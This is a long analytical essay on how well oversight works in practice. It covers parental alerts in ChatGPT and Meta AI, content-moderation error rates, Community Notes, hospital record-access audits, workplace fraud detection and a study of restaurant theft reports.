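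The two largest companies in this area have both decided against showing parents the conversations. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that parents who turn on supervision can see the topics their teenager has asked about over the past seven days. Meta introduced this in April 2026 for the chatbot inside its other apps and extended it to the separate Meta AI app in October.

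OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how the company alerts parents. Software first flags messages that suggest serious self-harm concerns or relate to acts of violence, and a small team of trained reviewers then examines the flagged cases. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, or ban the account over violence, the parent gets an email, text message or push notification. The alert gives the kind of problem found and only the information the parent needs to help. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI has also added alerts about eating disorders.

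| | Meta AI | ChatGPT | Monitoring app that copies messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the parent sees | Topics from the past seven days | A warning about certain serious risks | The messages themselves |
| Who judges whether something is wrong | The parent, from the topic alone | Software, then trained reviewers | The parent |
| What the parent has to do | Open the tool at least once a week | Respond to the warning | Open the app, read and judge |

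Meta's design still depends on a parent checking the tool, and one who checks once a month sees only about a quarter of that month. Even then, a topic like "nutrition" may mean that the teenager asked about a school project or about how to hide that they have stopped eating. A parent who asks about it will probably learn more than they could from the label, provided the child wants to talk.

With ChatGPT the parent doesn't review anything. OpenAI's software and staff do the noticing and judging, and the parent comes in only at the last of the five steps, when someone has to act. This avoids the low uptake of dashboards to some extent, although families still have to link their accounts, and either side can unlink them at any time. (If the teenager does, the parent gets a notice.)

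OpenAI has deliberately kept the alerts narrow. When it extended them in July 2026 to accounts banned for violent activity, it added a note to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) saying they weren't meant to cover topics such as fictional writing, gaming or abstract questions. This is reasonable because a system that wrongly alerted parents on 1 percent of ordinary days would send each family an average of three or four false warnings a year, some of them about suicide. But a stricter criterion also misses more real cases, which parents have no way to see.

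### Tests of ChatGPT's alerts

Two organisations tested the alerts in autumn 2026 by posing as teenagers in distress. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no parent received an alert. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. One tester wrote about needing to make a plan "to end it", according to Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Some of the conversations lasted an hour.

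The Institute did receive alerts on accounts that already had weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Fowler counts four alerts across all of its testing, while Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two for a set of 450 prompts. Neither figure translates directly into a hit rate. A parent needs only one alert about a crisis, so the number of accounts is a better denominator than the number of prompts. If there were 13 new accounts and the alerts worked independently on each, zero alerts would rule out a hit rate above about 21 percent for conversations like these.

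OpenAI disputed the findings. After the tests, it also disclosed that its systems can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account, which could explain some of the failures. Fowler replied that the testers also saw failures well after those first hours.

The second test allowed for this delay. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a research and advocacy group, set up four pairs of linked parent and teen accounts, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the researchers registered each teen account as a 13-year-old's and left the accounts alone for at least a day. From October 13 to 16, they asked the chatbot the same 30 questions from each teen account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. The parent accounts in the UK and Ireland received a warning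 within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The researchers checked the parent accounts in the US and Canada for at least five days, but those accounts received nothing.

Four accounts are far too few to establish a hit rate, because two out of four is compatible with any rate between about 7 and 93 percent. One account per country is also too few to tell whether the difference between countries reflects different rules, staffing on the day, or chance.

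The Institute suspected that alerts depend on a long history of sensitive conversations. The test is evidence against this, because the British and Irish accounts had almost no history when their alerts arrived. Perhaps OpenAI had changed something by mid-October, or the wording of the questions made the difference.

The Center's researchers received three alerts, two of them sent to the Irish parent, and all three concerned suicide and self-harm. No parent received an alert about eating disorders, although OpenAI had announced such alerts in August and the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers about eating disorders harmful. The Youth AI Safety Institute had received an eating disorder alert a month earlier on a paid account, while the Center used free accounts.

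Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) repeats the Center's statement that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in "almost all cases". This is consistent with "two of four" because the 120 opening questions led to only two alerts, which went to different parents. The 41 percent in the headline is how often ChatGPT's first answer was harmful. OpenAI sends alerts when there are signs that the teenager is in danger, not when ChatGPT gives a harmful answer. Some of the questions may have shown no such signs, in which case the reviewers could have been right not to alert parents.

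Delay has been a problem too. In an earlier test, Common Sense Media found that alerts about suicide or self-harm often took more than 24 hours to arrive. The 15-minute delay in the UK and Ireland is much shorter, and shows that software and reviewers can sometimes act quickly enough to help.

The main difficulty for parents is knowing how to interpret a lack of alerts. Suppose that 2 percent of teenagers have a conversation in a given month that should trigger an alert, and that the system catches half of them. A parent who gets no alert that month can lower their estimate of the chance that their teenager had such a conversation from 2 percent to about 1 percent. If the system catches one in ten, the estimate falls only to 1.8 percent. A parent who assumes all is well because there was no alert, and so asks fewer questions, could end up knowing less than before they linked the accounts.

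### What full transcripts would add

Parents with little time may catch less by reading chat logs than an unreliable alert system would. Suppose a teenager sends a chatbot 20 messages a day, and each message and its reply total 160 words. That is 22,400 words a week, or about an hour and a half of reading. A parent who spends ten minutes reading exchanges at random covers 11 percent of them. If the parent recognises half of the worrying exchanges they read, they have about a 5 percent chance of finding any particular one. An alert system that catches one in five would do better and take none of the parent's time.

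Parents wouldn't read at random. They could search for words like "suicide" or start with what their child wrote at two in the morning. A crisis that fills a whole evening is also harder to miss than a single exchange, so a determined parent with a transcript might do much better than 5 percent. But most parents don't open the tools they already have, so few would probably read like this every week.

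A transcript would help most after an alert, because the parent would then have a reason to open it and know what to look for. At present the parent learns that there may be a serious concern about self-harm, but not whether the child described a passing thought or a plan for that night. A few lines of the conversation could show how urgent the concern is. They could also expose things the child had good reason to keep private, for instance about their sexuality or the parent. OpenAI's approach lets reviewers decide what the parent needs, which protects the child's privacy but makes the parent dependent on people who don't know the family.

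Permanent parental access to the logs would probably change what teenagers write. Those who use a chatbot for things they can't discuss at home would have the most reason to stop. Some might talk to the parent instead, which would be good. Others might keep the problem to themselves or move to another service. If half of the worrying conversations moved elsewhere, a parent who read all the rest and recognised half of the problems in them would find only a quarter of the original number.

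Children can easily move to a service their parents don't monitor, or just to another ChatGPT account. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age and switch under-18s to the teen version. To test this, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, with talk of puberty and middle-school homework. Fowler reports that they eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts remained adult accounts.

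## How accurate people are at reviewing social media content

Social media companies pay thousands of people to review users' posts and decide which ones break the rules. This work, called content moderation, is the largest ongoing example of after-the-fact review. Moderators have training, written rules and software that selects what they should review. A parent checking a child's phone usually has none of these. Even so, about one in eleven of the posts that Facebook removes should have stayed up, according to its owner, Meta. It is much harder to find out what share of harmful posts moderators miss.

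### From posting to appeal

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, requires large platforms to publish reports on their moderation. In its Facebook report for the first half of 2025, Meta (2025) describes a process with roughly five stages, and a harmful post can be missed at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | How a harmful post gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Software scans posts, and users report some | The software doesn't recognise it and nobody reports it |
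| Queue | Software ranks flagged posts by severity, spread and likelihood of a violation | It waits while people go on seeing it |
| Decision | Software or a reviewer removes the post or leaves it up | The reviewer judges it harmless |
| Appeal | The person who posted or reported it asks for another review | The person who reported it gives up, or the second reviewer agrees with the first |
| Audit | Staff recheck a random sample of decisions | Nobody ever made a decision about it |

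Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and comments in the EU in those six months. Software made 81 percent of the removals, and people made the other 4.5 million or so. People also reviewed an unstated number of posts and left them up.

Platforms say little about how fast reviewers work, and the best-known figures are old. Paul Barrett of New York University estimated in 2020 that Facebook's 15,000 or so reviewers handled three million items a day, or 200 each. That allows 2.4 minutes per item in an eight-hour shift. In 2019, the journalist Casey Newton described a moderator at one of Facebook's contractors who took about 30 seconds per item and made up to 400 decisions a day. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's head, wrote in 2018 that reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases. At three million items a day, this would be at least 300,000 mistakes daily.

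Fewer people may now be reviewing content. In the first half of 2025, Meta listed about 7,900 reviewers for the EU's official languages, shared between Facebook and Instagram. The number of reviewers for Portuguese, the second-largest group, fell from 2,154 to 1,923 in the second half of the year, according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government comparison of eight platforms.

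### What the published error rates count

In January 2025 Meta estimated that one to two in every ten removals might be mistakes. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate and explains that it excludes action against large spam attacks. Meta then began publishing its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct (their positive predictive value). Precision was above 90 percent on Facebook and above 87 percent on Instagram in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the middle of 2026 it was around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

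TikTok's figures are higher than Meta's. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation was 99.2 percent accurate in the first half of 2025. For the second half, Global Dating Insights reports that software acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review, and that later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of those decisions. TikTok and Meta have different rules and may check their decisions in different ways, so their error rates aren't directly comparable.

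These figures cover either software and people together or software alone. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on what moderation records can prove, points out that the DSA requires error rates only for automated moderation. It quotes the detailed rules, which require accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". A platform can therefore comply without publishing how often its human reviewers are wrong.

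The companies do check their reviewers' work. Newton's moderator made more than 1,500 decisions a week, and a second employee rechecked 50 or 60 of them to produce an accuracy score, with a target of 95 percent. Chance alone can move the score by about seven points in either direction for a reviewer who is right 92 percent of the time, because the sample is so small. One week's score is therefore weak evidence of whether a reviewer meets the target. The moderator's more basic complaint was that the score measured agreement with the auditor. If they both left up an obvious advertisement for cocaine, his decision counted as correct.

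Appeals provide another way to estimate the error rate. People in the EU appealed 2.25 million Facebook removals in the first half of 2025, and Facebook restored 786,034 posts, which was 35 percent of those appealed and 3.3 percent of all removals. Some of the appeals concerned removals from before the period. The true error rate would be 35 percent if people appealed at random, and 3.3 percent if everyone whose post was wrongly removed appealed and won, but neither is the case. If one removal in ten was wrong in the EU too, appeals corrected about a third of the mistakes.

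The results also depend heavily on which rule the post had supposedly broken.

| Rule | Share of removals made by software | Posts restored per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12 |

Appeals led to more reversals for nudity than for hateful conduct, even though hate is harder to define. Software makes most of the nudity removals, so an appeal may be the first time a person looks at the picture. A reviewer who gets an appeal about an insult is more often checking another person's decision, and usually upholds it. We can't tell from the appeal figures whether the first reviewer was right or both reviewers had learned to apply a vague rule in the same way.

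Users whose reports Facebook rejected can also appeal. They appealed 1.94 million times over ordinary posts and comments, and Facebook removed the content in about 10 percent of those cases. Outside reviewers have disagreed with the platforms much more often. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the DSA, hears disputes about posts removed or left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Between April 2025 and March 2026, it overturned 61 percent of Facebook's decisions to leave up reported hate speech and 83 percent of TikTok's, according to the news story *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. Across all the dispute bodies, the figure was 52 percent of resolved disputes, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People who take a dispute this far probably have a stronger case than most, so these percentages would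 be far too high as estimates of how often reviewers are wrong in general.

Appeals are also weaker evidence of human accuracy when a machine decides them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who lose an account by mistake often find they can appeal only through more AI.

The share of user reports that lead to action is not a reliable measure of how well reviewers recognise harm, because many reports concern posts that broke no law or rule, and nobody knows how many. The Danish comparison by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found 9 actions per 100 reported items on Facebook and 64 on X in the second half of 2025. The share also depends on how reports are counted. For reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that regulators have approved, Facebook took 3 actions per 100 items in that period. In the previous six months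 it had removed content after 317 of 401 such notices, or 79 percent. New reporting templates came into force between the two periods, and one notice can list many items, so the drop may have little to do with reviewers.

### The posts that nobody flagged

Precision, appeals and audits all start from a decision that someone made, so they can miss harmful posts that nobody flagged. Suppose a platform has 2,000 harmful posts and removes 1,000 posts, 910 of them correctly. Its precision is 91 percent and its detection rate is 46 percent. If the number of harmful posts doubles and nobody flags any of the new ones, precision stays at 91 percent but the detection rate falls to 23 percent.

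Something like this may have happened on Facebook. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely more on user reports for less severe violations. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a campaign group's finding that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The group may count as hateful some comments that Meta's rules allow, so its figure doesn't prove that detection got worse, and Meta's precision figures can't show whether it did.

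Counting the posts that everyone missed requires checking posts that nobody selected for review. Facebook (2019) says it does this by sampling the content people see and labelling how much of it should not be there. The resulting measure, which the company calls prevalence, is a share of views, so a post seen by a million people counts a million times as much as a post seen by one. On Facebook, violent and graphic content made up 0.20 to 0.21 percent of views in the second quarter of 2026, or about one view in 500.

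Such samples have to be large. Ten thousand random views at a prevalence of 0.2 percent would include about 20 bad ones, but chance could easily make it 11 or 29. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a method that needs a smaller sample. Software picks risky-looking and widely seen content more often, and the calculation then corrects for this. A violation found in a risky-looking view that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection counts as 1,000 violating views, while one found in an ordinary view that had a 1 in 100,000 chance counts as 100,000. Because every view has some chance of selection, inaccurate risk scores make the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average.

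The people or programs labelling the sample also make mistakes, and when violations are this rare, even a low error rate can distort the measured prevalence. If the true prevalence is 0.1 percent, and a labeller catches 90 percent of the violations but wrongly marks one harmless view in 2,000, the measured prevalence is 0.14 percent. Pinterest found single human reviews so inconsistent that it required at least two independent reviewers per item, and a further decision when they disagreed.

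Meta has had the same problem. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.09–0.11 percent because new training and procedures changed how reviewers labelled the samples. Meta gave a similar explanation the previous quarter, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an earlier rise to better measurement. The measured rate therefore depends partly on how reviewers interpret the rule, as well as on what users see.

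Prevalence doesn't provide the missing hit rate, because it counts views of violating content that got past the whole system, whether software or people missed it. Comparing human reviewers with another detector can suggest an upper limit on their hit rate. TechCrunch reports that in early tests, Meta's newer AI systems found twice as much content soliciting adults for sex as human review teams did, while making over 60 percent fewer errors. If everything the AI found was a real violation, the human teams found at most half of what was there. The AI may have found more partly because a program can look at far more posts.

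### When two reviewers disagree

If nobody knows the right answer for a post, researchers can still measure how often two reviewers agree. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two people review the same 1,000 posts and each flags 50, but only 20 of those posts are the same. They agree about 940 of the 1,000 posts, or 94 percent, but they agree about only 25 percent of the 80 posts that at least one of them flagged.

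Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

Two people who each flag 5 percent of posts at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of them. With an observed agreement of 94 percent, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that works for any number of reviewers.

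People often disagree about which content is abusive. Wulczyn and colleagues (2017) reported an alpha of 0.45 for crowd workers marking personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions. Ross and colleagues (2016) asked internet users to judge German tweets about refugees and found alphas between 0.18 and 0.29 for hate speech. Showing some participants a definition of hate speech first moved their opinions towards the definition but didn't make them agree more with one another. A written rule evidently doesn't help much if readers still have to decide what it covers.

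Context changes only a small share of people's ratings of comments in public discussions. Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) had people rate Wikipedia comments with and without the preceding comment, and in one experiment about 5 percent of the labels flipped. The share could be much higher in private chats, where friends don't explain themselves to outsiders. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that people were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when told the dialect.

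Platforms also have few or no moderators for some languages. The Danish comparison found that none of the eight platforms had moderators for all 24 official EU languages. Facebook and Instagram together had 2,961 for Spanish and one for Maltese. The published error rates don't show whether having few moderators hurts accuracy. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored 24.7 percent of the Maltese posts that its software had removed, the highest rate of any language. But the rate was 20.6 percent for Spanish and 6.4 percent for Estonian, which had three moderators. A low rate can mean accurate software, few appeals, or reviewers who wrongly reject appeals. Meta also warns that some restored posts weren't removed by mistake and that it doesn't reverse every mistaken removal.

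Its report gives no accuracy figures by workload either, so we can't say how making 400 decisions a day affects a reviewer's accuracy. Haste would mainly cause reviewers to miss things, such as a weapon in the corner of a picture. Two reviewers may also both see a slur and disagree about whether the speaker was quoting it. More time or a second look can catch a missed detail but won't settle that kind of disagreement, which needs a clearer rule or someone with the authority to interpret the existing one.

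One way to tell careless mistakes from disagreement about the rule is to give reviewers the same post again some weeks later. A reviewer who reverses their own decision was probably careless or unsure the first time. If two reviewers gave different answers and each repeats their own, they disagree about the rule. Gordon and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, estimating how consistent individual raters were to separate stable opinions from noise. A program that detects toxic comments performed much worse when judged against those stable opinions than its usual score suggested, because many of the raters held different views.

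### What untrained crowds can do

Professional reviewers are expensive, and some platforms have turned to ordinary users. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen et al., 2021) provides the best-known evidence that this can work. The study used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated its accuracy from the headline and first sentence or so. The average rating of a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other.

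This result is less impressive than it may seem, because the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.62. Software had also already picked out the articles, so the participants didn't have to find the suspicious headlines among thousands of harmless ones.

Still, several people's combined judgement can be accurate even when each person's is weak. If each person is right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority of eleven 92 percent. Combining judgements can help even more when problems are rare. When a single reader reviewed the 2,000-entry log with one bad entry, about one flag in 41 was correct. If three such readers review it independently and an entry counts as flagged only when at least two of them choose it, the hit rate stays at one half but the false alarm rate drops from 1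 percent to 0.03 percent, so nearly half of the flags are correct.

The weakest assumption behind averaging people's judgments is that their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because everyone reads the same news, the average of 100 people is only about as accurate as the average of three people with independent errors. If a post is so misleading that each person has only a 40 percent chance of judging it correctly, a majority vote of eleven people is right just 25 percent of the time. Averaging also assumes that everyone is answering the same question. If half the group judges whether a comment is rude and the other half judges whether it breaks a rule, the average doesn't measure either one.

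Community Notes, a system on the social network X, tries to deal with shared errors. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) explains that a note appears under the post only if raters with diverse views broadly agree on it. A note that appeals to only one political side is therefore unlikely to appear, however many people on that side approve of it.

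The notes that do appear seem to be good. In 2024 a team of medical researchers checked 205 displayed notes about Covid vaccines and judged 97.5 percent of them entirely accurate. This figure again measures precision, and the trade-off is that most false posts never get a note. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked to have verified and found that the share with a displayed note ranged from 1.9 percent in sports to 5.1 percent in technology. Inaccurate posts got notes more often than accurate ones in every topic. But between 49 and 58 percent of the posts in each topic were accurate, so even if every technology note had gone to one of the remaining posts, at most about one in eight of those posts would have had a note.

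Most notes never get enough votes for a verdict. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which looked at 30,000 notes on health posts, the share was 87.9 percent. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the vote took another 7.2. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites an average delay of more than 24 hours for notes in general. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), which covers four years of data, also treats delay as the system's main weakness and lists political polarisation among the likely causes. Notes need agreement between people who usually disagree, which makes them more trustworthy but slows the verdict.

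The shortage of raters is getting worse as notes become easier to produce, perhaps because AI can now write them. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), volunteers submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35 percent. Together, these figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3 percent.

### Whether a crowd could review private AI logs

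A public post already has many readers, and Community Notes asks a few of them for an opinion. Normally, only an AI agent's owner can read its log. Having three people independently read the 2,000-entry log would take more than six hours of reading for each day of the agent's work. They would also see the owner's emails, purchases and medical appointments. Removing those details would protect the owner's privacy, but the readers might then be unable to tell a correct payment from a wrong one.

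Outsiders would also struggle to agree on the question. The 9:30 dental appointment was a mistake only because the user had asked for one in the afternoon. An outsider could catch this if the log included the instruction, but not if the user had mentioned it weeks earlier or assumed the agent knew. Three outsiders without that information would probably all approve the booking, and their agreement would make their verdict look more reliable than it was.

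A company could get more from strangers' reviews by asking narrower questions about a random sample of runs whose owners had agreed to the review. Most readers could use the log to answer a question like "Did the agent pay anyone the user had not named?", and the company could afford two or three readers per run. Like Facebook's prevalence measure, this would estimate how often the agent goes wrong across all its users, including in runs that nobody complained about. Owners of runs outside the sample would still have to find any wrong payments themselves.

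## What workplace log review detects and deters

An employer that checks its own staff's logs already has access to the records, knows what the job involves and can punish misconduct, so its reviews may both detect misconduct and deter it. Strangers reviewing an AI agent's log would lack these advantages.

The number of cases a review finds doesn't separate detection from deterrence. Suppose hospital staff improperly open 100 patient files a year and a review catches 20 percent of them. If the hospital announces the review and staff then improperly open only 40, the review still catches 20 percent, which is now 8 cases. Undetected violations have fallen from 80 to 32, but a manager who looked only at the number caught might conclude that the review had stopped working.

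### How fraud at work comes to light

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds that people committed through their jobs and ACFE members investigated. Tips uncovered 43 percent of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026). Internal audits came second. CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* reports that tips were almost three times as likely as internal audits to uncover a fraud, which puts audits at about 15 percent.

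These proportions have changed little. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), tips also accounted for 43 percent of detected frauds, internal audits for 14 percent, and management review, in which managers check the business's records themselves, for 13 percent. ACFE's 2018 figures were 40, 15 and 13 percent.

Management review is the closest of these methods to log reading by non-experts, and it appears to work slowly. The typical fraud in the 2026 report lasted 12 months before detection. If half of all frauds last at least a year and the chance of discovery is the same every month, that chance is about 5.6 percent for all methods together (0.944¹² ≈ 0.5). If management review still makes 13 percent of the discoveries, its monthly chance of finding a given fraud is about 0.7 percent. The true figure is lower, because the data omit frauds that nobody discovered.

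Many managers who missed a fraud probably never looked at the records. Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, an accounting firm's summary of the 2026 study, lists a lack of management review among three weaknesses that together accounted for 70 percent of frauds. A tip can also begin with a record, for instance when a clerk notices a strange invoice and calls the company's hotline. And if a tip exposes a fraud in March, the audit in June can no longer be the first to find it.

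Figures on computer security also leave out breaches that nobody detected. The telecoms company Verizon analysed more than 22,000 data breaches for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), but it counts an incident as a breach only once someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party.

Employers that carried out surprise audits had a median fraud loss 50 percent lower than others, according to Porte Brown. Much of the difference probably reflects the kind of employer that adopts such measures rather than the checking itself. Employers with a formal code of conduct also had a median loss 50 percent lower, although a code can't detect a missing payment. Job rotation and compulsory holidays were associated with a 49 percent reduction. They may help because they temporarily put someone with no reason to hide anything in charge of the records.

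### Who opened the patient's file

Hospital staff often need a patient's records quickly, so hospitals tend to let them open many more files than they need and rely on the log to expose abuse. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes how this North Carolina hospital system searches its log. Software combines the log with personnel data and flags accesses that match a rule, such as when the employee and the patient are co-workers, relatives or neighbours, or when the patient is a VIP. The privacy office uses reports of these accesses to audit staff.

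A match doesn't prove misconduct, since nurses sometimes treat their neighbours. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (Hedda and colleagues, 2018) examined such rules using a week of data from a large record system, about 8 million accesses. Five simple reasons could explain between 16 and 43 percent of the high-risk accesses. This is a minimum, because other accesses could have had good reasons outside those five. Some flags also came up more often than expected in theory. Staff may have been looking up people they knew, but hospital workers also tend to live nearby and get treated where they work.

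Even a selective rule can produce too many flags to investigate. In a system of that size, rules that flagged one access in a thousand would produce 8,000 flags a week. Removing 43 percent of them automatically would leave 4,560. Reviewing those at two minutes each would take 152 hours, or about a full working week for four people.

Ranking the accesses lets reviewers start with the most suspicious and stop when they run out of time. Boxwala and colleagues (2011) trained statistical models for this on 1,291 accesses that privacy officers had labelled as suspicious or appropriate, and tested them on 58 accesses that separate investigations had found to be improper. Two models identified 76 and 79 percent of the improper accesses. The trained factory inspectors described earlier did about as well. However, all 58 cases had already attracted someone's attention, so subtler snooping may be harder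 to detect.

Some hospitals don't follow up on automatic flags. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, the Minnesota Department of Health found that 34 percent of hospitals acted on flags from their record systems, compared with 57 percent of clinics. Eight percent of hospitals did nothing to check whether staff had deliberately opened files without authorisation.

### Seven thousand files in Melbourne

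In 2023 the Alfred, a large hospital in Melbourne, dismissed a pharmacist for opening more than 7,000 patients' records without a clinical reason. Alfred Health's *Privacy central to patient trust* (2023) attributes this to personal curiosity. Cosoleto's *Pharmacist sacked after accessing 7000 patient records* reports that the accesses went on for four years before an investigation began in June 2023. The hospital was later able to write to every patient affected, which shows that it had a usable record of what the pharmacist had done.

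The hospital didn't say publicly how it found out. Pulse+IT, an Australian news site about health technology, noted that one outlet credited a colleague who had spotted an unusual access to their own My Health Record, a separate national system. Another outlet credited a patient. If either account is right, the discovery began with someone who noticed something odd, not with a routine review of the hospital's log.

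The size of the log can't fully explain why this took so long. If someone had checked a random one in every thousand accesses and recognised half of the improper ones, the chance of catching at least one of the 7,000 would have been about 97 percent, assuming each detection was independent of the others. So either hardly anyone was checking the log, or the improper accesses looked ordinary to the people who were.

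The pharmacist's accesses may well have looked ordinary. Opening files is part of a pharmacist's job, and 7,000 files over four years is about eight per working day. A Pulse+IT reader pointed out that a triage nurse in a city hospital may legitimately read hundreds a day, so a simple limit on volume would flag the wrong people. But the pharmacist had also looked at the records of fellow staff, according to The Age's *The Alfred Hospital pharmacist spies on thousands of patient records* (2023). A rule that flagged access to co-workers' records might have caught some of those accesses. The hospital said afterwards that it was adding monitoring to detect unusual behaviour.

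One confirmed flag can lead to many more if someone then checks everything else the employee did. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes a hospital that searched its log for further suspicious accesses and found that someone had opened thousands of records from a terminal an employee used. The log showed which terminal was used, but if staff share logins or leave a terminal unlocked, even a perfect reviewer may not be able to tell who opened a file.

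### Checking one patient or a few hundred accesses

A log review is much easier when it concerns a single file. In South Australia, health officials checked who had opened the records of a man accused of killing his father, a well-known football coach. The New Daily's *High-profile privacy breach at SA hospital* (2016) reports that the audit found 13 staff who had done so without authorisation. The officials could guess that this file would attract curious people, and they had a manageable list of names to check. Anyone on the list who hadn't been involved in the man's care needed to explain why they had opened the file.

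Broader audits can find snooping too. During an audit, privacy staff at the health authority in Winnipeg, Canada, caught a hospital pharmacist snooping, according to Pharmacy Times' *Health-System Pharmacist Fired for Illicitly Accessing Health Records*. Reviewers in Canterbury, New Zealand, by contrast, checked 479 accesses to a new shared database and judged all of them legitimate, according to news relayed by Dissent (2015) in *Preliminary review reveals no improper data access to shared online medical records*.

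The Canterbury result is consistent with a large number of improper accesses. Even if the sample was random and the reviewers missed nothing, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of improper access at about 0.6 percent. In a system with 8 million accesses a week, that could mean about 50,000 improper ones.

### When a small chance of getting caught is enough

A review that misses nearly everything can still deter people. Suppose a waiter could pocket $50 but would lose $2,000 in earnings if caught. In purely financial terms, the theft pays only if the $50 exceeds *p·L*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the resulting loss. Even if the review misses 39 thefts in 40, *p* is 2.5 percent and *p·L* is $50, so the waiter gains nothing on average by stealing.

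Log review deters a waiter from stealing only if he believes he could be caught and punished. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that employers and governments could save money by checking rarely and punishing severely. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) point out in *Cleaning House*, a study of theft in American restaurants, that few firms do this.

### Theft reports in 392 restaurants

The restaurants belonged to five chains and already recorded every order on a computer system. Their managers began receiving a weekly report from a program called Restaurant Guard, which searched these records for six known types of theft and named the servers responsible. In the most common type, a customer pays for a drink, and the server moves it on the computer to a new table that has ordered the same thing. The server then reprints the first bill without the drink and keeps the difference.

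Pierce and colleagues compared each restaurant before and after the reports began, using restaurants that hadn't yet started as a control group. The supplier's installation team visited the restaurants on its own schedule, so the starting dates had little to do with the amount of theft. The supplier also ran the program on older records, so the researchers could measure theft from before managers could see any reports.

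| Weekly result per restaurant | Change after the reports began |
|---|---|
| Theft the program identified | Down $24, or 22 percent |
| Total revenue | Up $2,975, or about 7 percent |
| Drink sales | Up $927, or about 10.5 percent |

The weekly reduction in theft grew from $7 to $48 over the first three months, although the researchers couldn't observe every restaurant for that long. If the program had only startled people, its effect would probably have been largest at the beginning.

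Nearly all the improvement came from existing servers changing their behaviour. Servers who had stolen before were more likely to leave than others, but they rarely left within two weeks of a report, which suggests most of them quit rather than being fired. Managers told the researchers they couldn't easily replace so many people. Many also told staff about the new program instead of confronting anyone directly.

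The rise in revenue is harder to explain. It was more than 120 times as large as the fall in recorded theft. The program reported only thefts so blatant that a server couldn't defend them, so part of the extra revenue may be money that servers had been stealing unnoticed. Servers may also have worked harder to earn in tips what they could no longer steal, and the 2013 draft favours this explanation. The published version, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), also considers whether servers felt more closely watched in general or were responding to a fairer workplace.

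The 22 percent figure would overstate the fall in theft if servers had switched to tricks the program couldn't detect. But revenue rose, which would not be expected if they had only replaced one kind of theft with another.

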